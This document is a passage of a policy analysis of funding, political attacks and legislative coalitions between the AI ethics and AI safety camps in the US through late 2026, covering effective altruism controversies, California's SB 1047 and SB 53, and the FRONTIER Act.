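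Four years before Politico's articles, critics had used the same reasoning against the AI ethics camp. In *The Invention of 'Ethical AI'* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies encouraged academic talk of ethics to avoid legally binding limits on their products. His argument is mainly about who chooses the research questions. A company that funds research on voluntary principles doesn't need to censor it, because the researchers will be working on principles instead of drafting bans.

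Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They argued that companies fund academics to look responsible, influence universities and their events, affect which questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic researchers they can use later. The comparison suggests motives, but internal documents released in court revealed the tobacco companies' motives, and the Abdallas had no evidence as direct for AI.

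The clearest example of an employer trying to change what its researchers publish also comes from the ethics side. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the paper on the dangers of language models or remove its employees' names. She objected and lost her job. Google says she resigned, but she says the company fired her. The paper was published anyway, and her case shows that a researcher's employer may be a poor guide to her opinions.

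Critics on the right apply the label "woke AI" to work on discrimination and misinformation, whoever funds it. In 2025 the Trump administration promised to make companies with federal contracts supply language models that fit its views on climate change, transgender identity and diversity programmes, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). The administration described the aim as "truthfulness and ideological neutrality".

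Cruz's letter to RAND combined the two accusations. He linked RAND to effective altruist money and AI companies, and also brought up "woke AI 'safety' standards" at NIST and RAND's earlier research on misinformation. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which gets the direction of the money backwards, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. An opponent of all AI regulation has little reason to distinguish between the two camps, so researchers who spent years insisting on the difference may find that it doesn't protect them.

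### The campaign against effective altruism in autumn 2026

The campaign followed an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Within days the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks described organisations linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for rules that would weaken America against China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. President Trump wrote, without naming anyone or offering evidence, that people who warn about AI would soon turn out to be working for others who did not have the country's interests at heart.

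Later that month a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, attributed it to an unnamed political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House, so later press references to "a White House memo" make it sound more official than it was. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. The memo lists Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

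Anthropic's leaders have personal ties to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and once shared a home with her brother, Dario. An Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. But Dario Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister has said of the label, "I don't identify with that terminology". Anthropic now has a commercial reason to keep its distance, so readers may doubt that these denials are complete. Still, someone can share friends and concerns with a movement without taking instructions from it.

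Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, went further. He argued that effective altruists want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Sacks also remains financially tied to a venture capital firm with large AI investments, and in May he persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have tightened oversight of new models, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal. Money alone doesn't discredit an argument, but Sacks's stake in companies that a rule would affect is a more direct interest than RAND's research grants.

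The label's appeal is partly partisan. Forlini (2026) noted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that 70% of the movement's members leaned left in a 2024 survey. But Republicans aren't the only ones who dislike the movement. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

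Members of the effective altruism movement replied mostly by pointing to its other work. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health gets much more money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, wrote that he at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. He also acknowledged that some members think preventing extinction outweighs any short-term concern, a view AlgorithmWatch had criticised from the ethics side.

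### The Stanford Review's network

In an article that autumn, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, tried to document the connections in detail and claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown in AI. The article covered the July letter from company employees, the METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that the companies were gambling with people's lives.

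The method was to start with each person involved and look for any link to the movement. The links included:

- accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public website;
- former jobs at organisations with effective altruist donors;
- political donations;
- marriages and past relationships, including whom Redwood's founder had once dated.

A reader of the investigation could reasonably want to know some of this, such as that Redwood depends heavily on one funder and that METR's founder started an effective altruism society as a student. But the article doesn't dispute any finding in the investigators' 91-page report, and it prints no replies from the people it names.

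It also contains mistakes that matter to the argument. It describes Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark is its president. It also connects Steven Adler, one of the letter's supporters, to Anthropic because he donated to a political committee that gets money from a group Anthropic funds. But according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Anthropic had barred the group from using its money to influence federal elections, and the money that reached the committees came from other donors.

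The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on a new account with no followers. Three people, two of them known for warning about AI, shared the announcement within 15 minutes. Somebody clearly planned the publicity, but people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and the planning doesn't show that he invented his concern.

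Tracing links this way will find a network almost anywhere. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and Palantir, whose chief technology officer was attacking effective altruism that same month. By the newspaper's method, this would be equally weak evidence of a coordinated campaign against effective altruism.

### How much money each side has

| Source | Amount | What it is for | Status |
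|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $336 million, as Loi and colleagues counted it | Safety research focused on alignment | Given |
| Coefficient Giving | $97 million | CSET | Given |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Redwood Research | Given |
| Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Resolution | Awarded |
| Ten foundations in Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | AI that serves people, including work on rights and labour | Pledged |
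| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | Given |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Charity, causes mostly undecided | Pledged |

The rows cover different years and some may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The Redwood figure comes from Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Humanity AI's pledge averages about $100 million a year from all ten foundations combined, less than Coefficient Giving has awarded to Resolution alone. On this evidence, critics are right that a single donor dominates the safety side. The ethics side has more donors, so each has less power, but large foundations there also choose priorities and grantees.

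Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, have given mostly to causes other than AI. According to Forbes India, the largest share of their giving has gone to global health. The Malaria Consortium alone has received $308 million, nearly as much as the total funding that Loi and colleagues found for alignment. Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label" of effective altruism.

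Companies and investors who oppose new rules also spend money on politics. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on campaign advertising). The group belongs to neither camp, but its spending affects which of their proposals can pass.

These sums may soon look small. Tuna and Moskovitz had donated more than $4 billion by late 2025, by Forbes India's count. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and reached a value of $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027,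 according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and nobody knows how much will go to AI research rather than malaria or animal welfare. Before the listing, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, an estimate that also depends on OpenAI selling shares.

Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares could sincerely want a tough investigation of Anthropic and still lose money if it finds problems. The same wealth may also make labels harder to apply. If a civil rights group accepts a grant from an Anthropic founder to study biased hiring software, its funding will suggest the safety camp, though its research is typical of the ethics camp.

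### What disclosure could settle

Most of the institutions named here disclose something, but often not the detail that would answer the charge. Several practices would help:

- **Funding on the publication itself.** A report would name the donor, the amount, the purpose and the donor's share of the institute's income. The rule should cover informal papers as well. Alstott's licensing plan reached about 40 congressional staff, and a line about the grant would have let them judge it for themselves.
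- **The terms of the work.** Authors would state who chose the questions, who saw drafts and whether anyone could block publication. METR did much of this in its report on OpenAI. A false statement would be a serious matter, so a clear one is good evidence that the funder did not change the answers.
- **Selection criteria, including old versions.** Horizon could have kept the 2022 wording online with an explanation of why it changed.
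- **Shares in affected companies.** Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Others who advise on AI rules could publish their holdings or sell them.
- **Named donors for political spending.** Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its committees. Leading the Future names its donors, though it also funds a group that does not. Transformer, which criticised Public First Action for this, noted the irony of a group that campaigns for transparency hiding its donors.

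Fellows in government need an additional rule because they help write the law. Stretton's proposal would keep them away from any subject in which their funder has an interest. Applied strictly, this would stop an AI fellow from working on AI, which defeats the purpose of the placement. A more workable rule might let fellows explain the technology but leave drafting the clauses to permanent staff, and name each fellow's funder on the office's public staff list. Ben Buchanan, an academic who advised Biden on AI under the same 1970 law, faced a similar complaint. He replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff, and that Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

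Groups that publish details of their staff and supporters are easier to write about than groups that hide their donors. Politico and the Stanford Review both relied on information that their targets had published, such as Horizon's staff pages and Encode AI's list of supporters. Journalists could reduce this disadvantage of disclosure by reporting secrecy as prominently as they report a grant.

Disclosure also does little to change the fact that most of the field's money comes from people with one set of worries. Even if every safety researcher fully disclosed their funding, officials would still hear from more of them than from researchers with other concerns. Other donors could pay for other research, as the Humanity AI foundations are now doing, or governments could employ more experts themselves. Zwetsloot told Politico that he also wanted governments to do this, and hoped for a day when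 fellowships like Horizon's were "no longer necessary".

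## Who works with whom when laws are made

Sponsor lists, joint letters and testimony show whom people were willing to associate with publicly, so they bear more directly on the erosion claim than grants, which show who was willing to fund a researcher. Two of the claim's premises are that people who agree on a policy instrument start to work together, and that working together makes them care less about their camp. Since 2024, campaigns over AI bills in California and Washington have produced enough records to test the first premise and, more weakly, the second.

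Some of these records are stronger evidence of cooperation than others. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, and its staff then normally help to draft the text and lead the campaign for it. Supporting a bill can take only a few seconds. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) transcribes a hearing on SB 53 at which each side had two witnesses, who got two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. A joint letter falls between the two, because the signatories all accepted the text but one person may have written it.

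### California's two bills

Three groups co-sponsored SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on behalf of its parent research group. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The third, Encode Justice, is a youth group that began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and Fortune (2024) described it as a movement for "safe and equitable AI".

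They gave different reasons for supporting the same bill. In a California Senate press release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke of holding large technology companies accountable for "their outsized influence and unchecked power", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode spoke of protecting the public from potential harms. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding extinction plausible, because AI could also help someone attack infrastructure or build a bioweapon. This is close to what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

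The cooperation was partly a trade, though. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The cluster would have done little to prevent a catastrophe, but including it gave the sponsor most concerned with corporate power a provision that served its own goals.

The opposition did not divide by camp either. Industry associations opposed the bill, and so did academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The state chamber of commerce (CalChamber 2024) quotes the researchers' complaint about "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". The ethics camp had also used the word "hypothetical" in objecting to the 2023 pause letter, but these researchers were defending open-source research and California's economy.

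The alliance continued after the veto, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 the following year with a third sponsor, the Secure AI Project. Civil society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Supporters included TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy, a local group that works on surveillance. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, and the Assembly passed the final version 45 to 7 in September, according to the California Legislature (2025).

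The sponsors kept working together even as legislators weakened the bill. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and let developers keep risk assessments for internal models out of public view. The concessions hurt both people who wanted early warnings of loss of control and those who wanted local rules or public scrutiny.

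Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety", which is notable wording for a group that works on economic fairness. But a press release is weak evidence about identity, because its writers choose words that suit the occasion. Calvin's career is slightly stronger evidence. By 2026 he had left the safety group to become general counsel at Encode, his former partner.

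### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so both camps have depended on the states. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing rules on both biased hiring software and frontier models. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote is weak evidence of cooperation, because senators only had to dislike the moratorium to vote for removing it.

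The Trump administration then tried to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy that would treat laws such as Colorado's AI Act, on discrimination by automated systems, as pre-empted where they conflicted with federal rules. Colorado had already replaced that law with a weaker one in May.

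The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, fought each of these moves. Its director, Alan Butler, argued that a president cannot erase state laws by order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). For researchers who study discrimination, pre-emption threatened existing laws.

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have pre-empted state laws on how developers build models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office named two of the laws affected, one requiring summaries of training data and one on marking AI-generated content.

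Unions and consumer advocates attacked the draft federal AI bill's three-year pause on state laws (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group also criticized the draft, but for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The package was split up in July. Eleven bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would bar states from adding obligations in those three areas, but would not affect general consumer and civil rights law, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for minors.

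This narrowing removed much of the threat to state laws on present harms and kept the measures that safety groups wanted. Lori Trahan's office then quoted nine approving organisations in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode and the auditing institute AVERI were positive but wanted further changes, and AVERI did not want state laws to lapse before their federal replacements were ready. None of the nine was a union, a civil rights group or an ethics research institute. A sponsor's office chooses whom to quote, so a group's absence doesn't mean it opposed the bill.

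The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). On 16 September it joined 19 other organisations in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), calling for a federal "floor", meaning minimum standards that states could exceed. Trahan adopted this idea in her outline of a revised bill, released on 19 November, which would keep stricter state laws in force.

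The letter may have helped bring about the change, but the election may have too. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress two weeks earlier, so Trahan needed Republican votes less. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December.

The introduced bill is still in committee, and nobody has published the full text of the new version. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a panel on 1 December, neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, expected a comprehensive law within a year. President Trump could also veto a bill he thought would hold the industry back. With a federal floor, somebody would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one.

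US governors proposed a different compromise on 22 November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they want the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI. Fiefia takes a similar view. This division makes administrative sense, but Congress would handle catastrophic risk while the fifty states handled most of the ethics camp's subjects, so people from the two camps would have fewer reasons to meet.

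### Who supported what

Consumer, privacy and labour groups are on the ethics side of the table because they campaign mainly about present harms. Many of them are older than either camp and would probably not call themselves AI ethics groups. Encode is on the safety side because of the bills it has recently backed, although it began by campaigning about bail algorithms.

| Episode | Ethics side | Safety side | Security side |
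|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Economic Security California Action co-sponsored; labour groups supported | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored | No think tank among the sponsors |
| SB 53, 2025 | Economic Security California Action co-sponsored; Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and unions supported | Encode and Secure AI Project co-sponsored | No think tank among the sponsors |
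| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Unions and consumer advocates opposed | One group said it did too little | No prominent position |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None among the nine organisations quoted in praise | Encode and AVERI praised it and wanted changes; ARI wanted "critical changes" | A Carnegie Endowment fellow praised it |
| Letter to the Senate, September 2026 | Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Knowledge signed; AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and EPIC did not | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Secure AI Project signed | RAND, CSET, CNAS and CSIS did not sign |

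Most of the security think tanks did not sign. Many research organisations avoid taking positions on bills, and US law limits how much lobbying charities can do, which is why several signatories are separate "Action" groups. These limits may partly explain why AI Now and Data & Society are missing. So the table is better evidence about campaigners than about the policy researchers who write reports.

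Security arguments still influenced Congress. Members of both parties spent November trying to add tighter chip export rules to the annual defence bill. That effort had its own bills and supporters and did not depend on the FRONTIER Act.

### A common opponent or a common programme

Groups that fought the moratorium in 2025 needed to agree only that states should keep their powers, so their shared opposition doesn't show that they want the same laws. A better test of their alliance is whether they can agree on what a government should do and whether they keep working together after the immediate threat has passed.

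The September letter meets the first part of this test. Besides a federal floor, its signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, which have spent decades on ordinary consumer harms, signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In 2023 many people on the ethics side would have called such a warning a distraction.

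However, the programme follows the safety camp's priorities. The letter does not mention discrimination or surveillance, and it mentions children's chatbots only in a sentence about other measures that deserve attention. The consumer groups accepted the safety groups' reasons for this bill without requiring them to discuss the consumer groups' own reasons.

There is at least one example in the other direction. In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups led 40 organisations in asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation. Their concerns included discrimination by employers. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, added its name after Congress received the request, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Signing late took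 little effort, but the Future of Life Institute had nothing obvious to gain from it.

The partnership between Encode and the Economic Security groups is the strongest evidence of a lasting alliance. It began with SB 1047, continued after the veto and produced SB 53. Economic Security Project Action, the national sister organization of the California group, then signed the September letter with Encode.

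A wider alliance also continued after the midterm elections. Two days after the vote, more than 50 groups urged Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who would support binding rules, protect state laws and refuse money from industry political committees. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* names Demand Progress, ARI, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project as the leaders. All four had been behind the September letter, Demand Progress through its lobbying arm. They kept working together when they were no longer defending or attacking a single bill, which supports the premise that shared instruments lead to joint work.

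A common opponent is still a large part of what draws the groups together. One of the three demands was about industry money, and a Demand Progress adviser spoke of "billionaire AI CEOs". On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many people on the left had distrusted safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She thought that anger about data centres and fear of uncontrolled AI agents had come together in 2026. She also said that the more technocratic safety people were hesitant about talking to politicians such as Bernie Sanders. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits the timing of the letters.

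If the alliance depends mainly on hostility to the companies, a good offer from them could break it. For example, the companies could accept strict audits of frontier models in return for federal pre-emption of state laws on hiring software, which would tempt a group concerned only with extinction. The floor that both sides asked for in September would rule out such a deal, so whether both keep supporting that clause would show whether the alliance holds.

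### Two letters, three years apart

The ethics camp responded quickly and with hostility to the pause letter of March 2023. DAIR issued a statement within days. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

Few ethics-side institutes seem to have replied to "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. DAIR, AI Now and Data & Society have made no prominent statement on it. They may have changed their minds, but their silence could also have other explanations.

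| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sign | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Request | Stop training the largest models for six months | Government support for tools to slow automated AI research if necessary |
| Reason for the ethics camp to reply | It cited work by Gebru, Bender and others | None so direct |
| Replies from ethics institutes | Several, mostly critical | Few or none |

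Gebru and her co-authors had a personal reason to answer the 2023 letter, but in 2026 nobody cited them or asked them to sign. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models.

The wording also gave critics less to attack. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the drafters for avoiding the word "pause" and for not setting out the full danger. This let people sign without accepting any particular view of the risks. The approach worked among employees, but researchers outside the companies could not join even if they agreed.

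Replies to other statements that summer better show how the argument had moved. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned that time to prepare for cyberattacks carried out by AI was limited. JB Branch of Public Citizen called the warning hypocritical but did not dismiss the danger as speculative. He argued that if the threat justified urgent government action, it also justified "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" for the companies, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports.

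Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, responded similarly to Dario Amodei's September essay. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make serious harms worse, and welcomed his saying so. But he did not trust the industry to restrain itself, and pointed out that Amodei's worries had not delayed Anthropic's share listing. He thought outside monitors would achieve little without government penalties behind them.

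The criticism has partly shifted from whether the danger is real to who should control the response, a narrower disagreement that legislation can address. But AI Now has not joined the safety camp. According to AI Now Institute's *Press*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished in November between real safety concerns and "unsubstantiated extinction claims". This is consistent with her earlier criticism of AI safety organisations and suggests she has kept her position while the politics around her has changed.

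AI Now's staff also continued to choose their own subjects. In June 2026 its researchers testified to the Senate Banking Committee and to a House subcommittee on protecting workers, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The people negotiating the FRONTIER Act worked with different committees.

### Two texts written together

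Writing a text together requires more agreement than signing a letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, brought together more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio. Carina Prunkl, one of its two lead writers, had proposed with Whittlestone that researchers replace the near-term and long-term labels with four scales. Raji has also contributed to the report series.

The cooperation did not guarantee the ethics camp's subjects a place in the report. The 2025 edition had sections on bias and loss of control. The 2026 edition kept loss of control, alongside reliability, but dropped the separate section on bias. It also dropped the sections on privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration, although it covered jobs and human autonomy. The organisers had narrowed the report to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

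A narrower scope is easier to defend in a report meant to inform governments about fast-moving technology, and other bodies publish reviews of bias. But the choice of scope mattered more than the choice of people, and it shows that experts from different backgrounds can keep working together while their shared text moves towards one side's concerns.

The other text is a joint statement that appeared in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people could remain in control of it. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had described a much faster path in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon produces superhuman systems and one of the two endings is human extinction.

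The two groups had often appeared as opposites, but both thought that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that AI systems should not control critical systems. Both supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and wanted governments to build more expertise. They also agreed that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside one company would be bad. They still disagreed about how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

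This agreement is good evidence that people with opposite forecasts can support the same policy measures, but weaker evidence about the ethics and safety camps, because the dispute was mainly about the pace of AI. Neither side had to decide whether a biased benefits system matters as much as an escaped model, and most of the shared measures deal with advanced AI. Kokotajlo signed the September letter to the Senate the following year, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not.

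### What policy staff say about the work

Policy staff have published few accounts of their daily work, and most of those also promote a position. These accounts are testimony, so it helps to consider what each writer gained by publishing.

Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, said she had concerns about the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, as did many people who discussed it online. She thought the bill that emerged seven weeks later, after "substantial engagement and feedback", was the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she still wanted changes. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now also credited the bill's authors with listening to civil society "across the spectrum". Both comments appeared in Trahan's own release, so they come from people who were satisfied enough to be quoted. Neither names anyone from the ethics camp whom they worked with.

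In June 2023, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the group Encode Justice wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to object to private briefings on AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall asking him to open the meetings to the public and to consider people affected by badly designed AI systems. Schumer then held nine closed forums. They write that technology executives had extraordinary access to these forums, and in their view the resulting report contained little about safeguards.

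Their account is useful for the erosion claim because of its date. Encode was already working with a digital rights group a year before it helped sponsor SB 1047, so that bill did not create its ties to people outside the safety camp. The account also describes an ordinary obstacle to joint work, since researchers cannot meet opponents at hearings that are closed to them.

These accounts describe drafts, meetings and people who would or would not listen. None of the writers says the work changed how they thought about the other camp.
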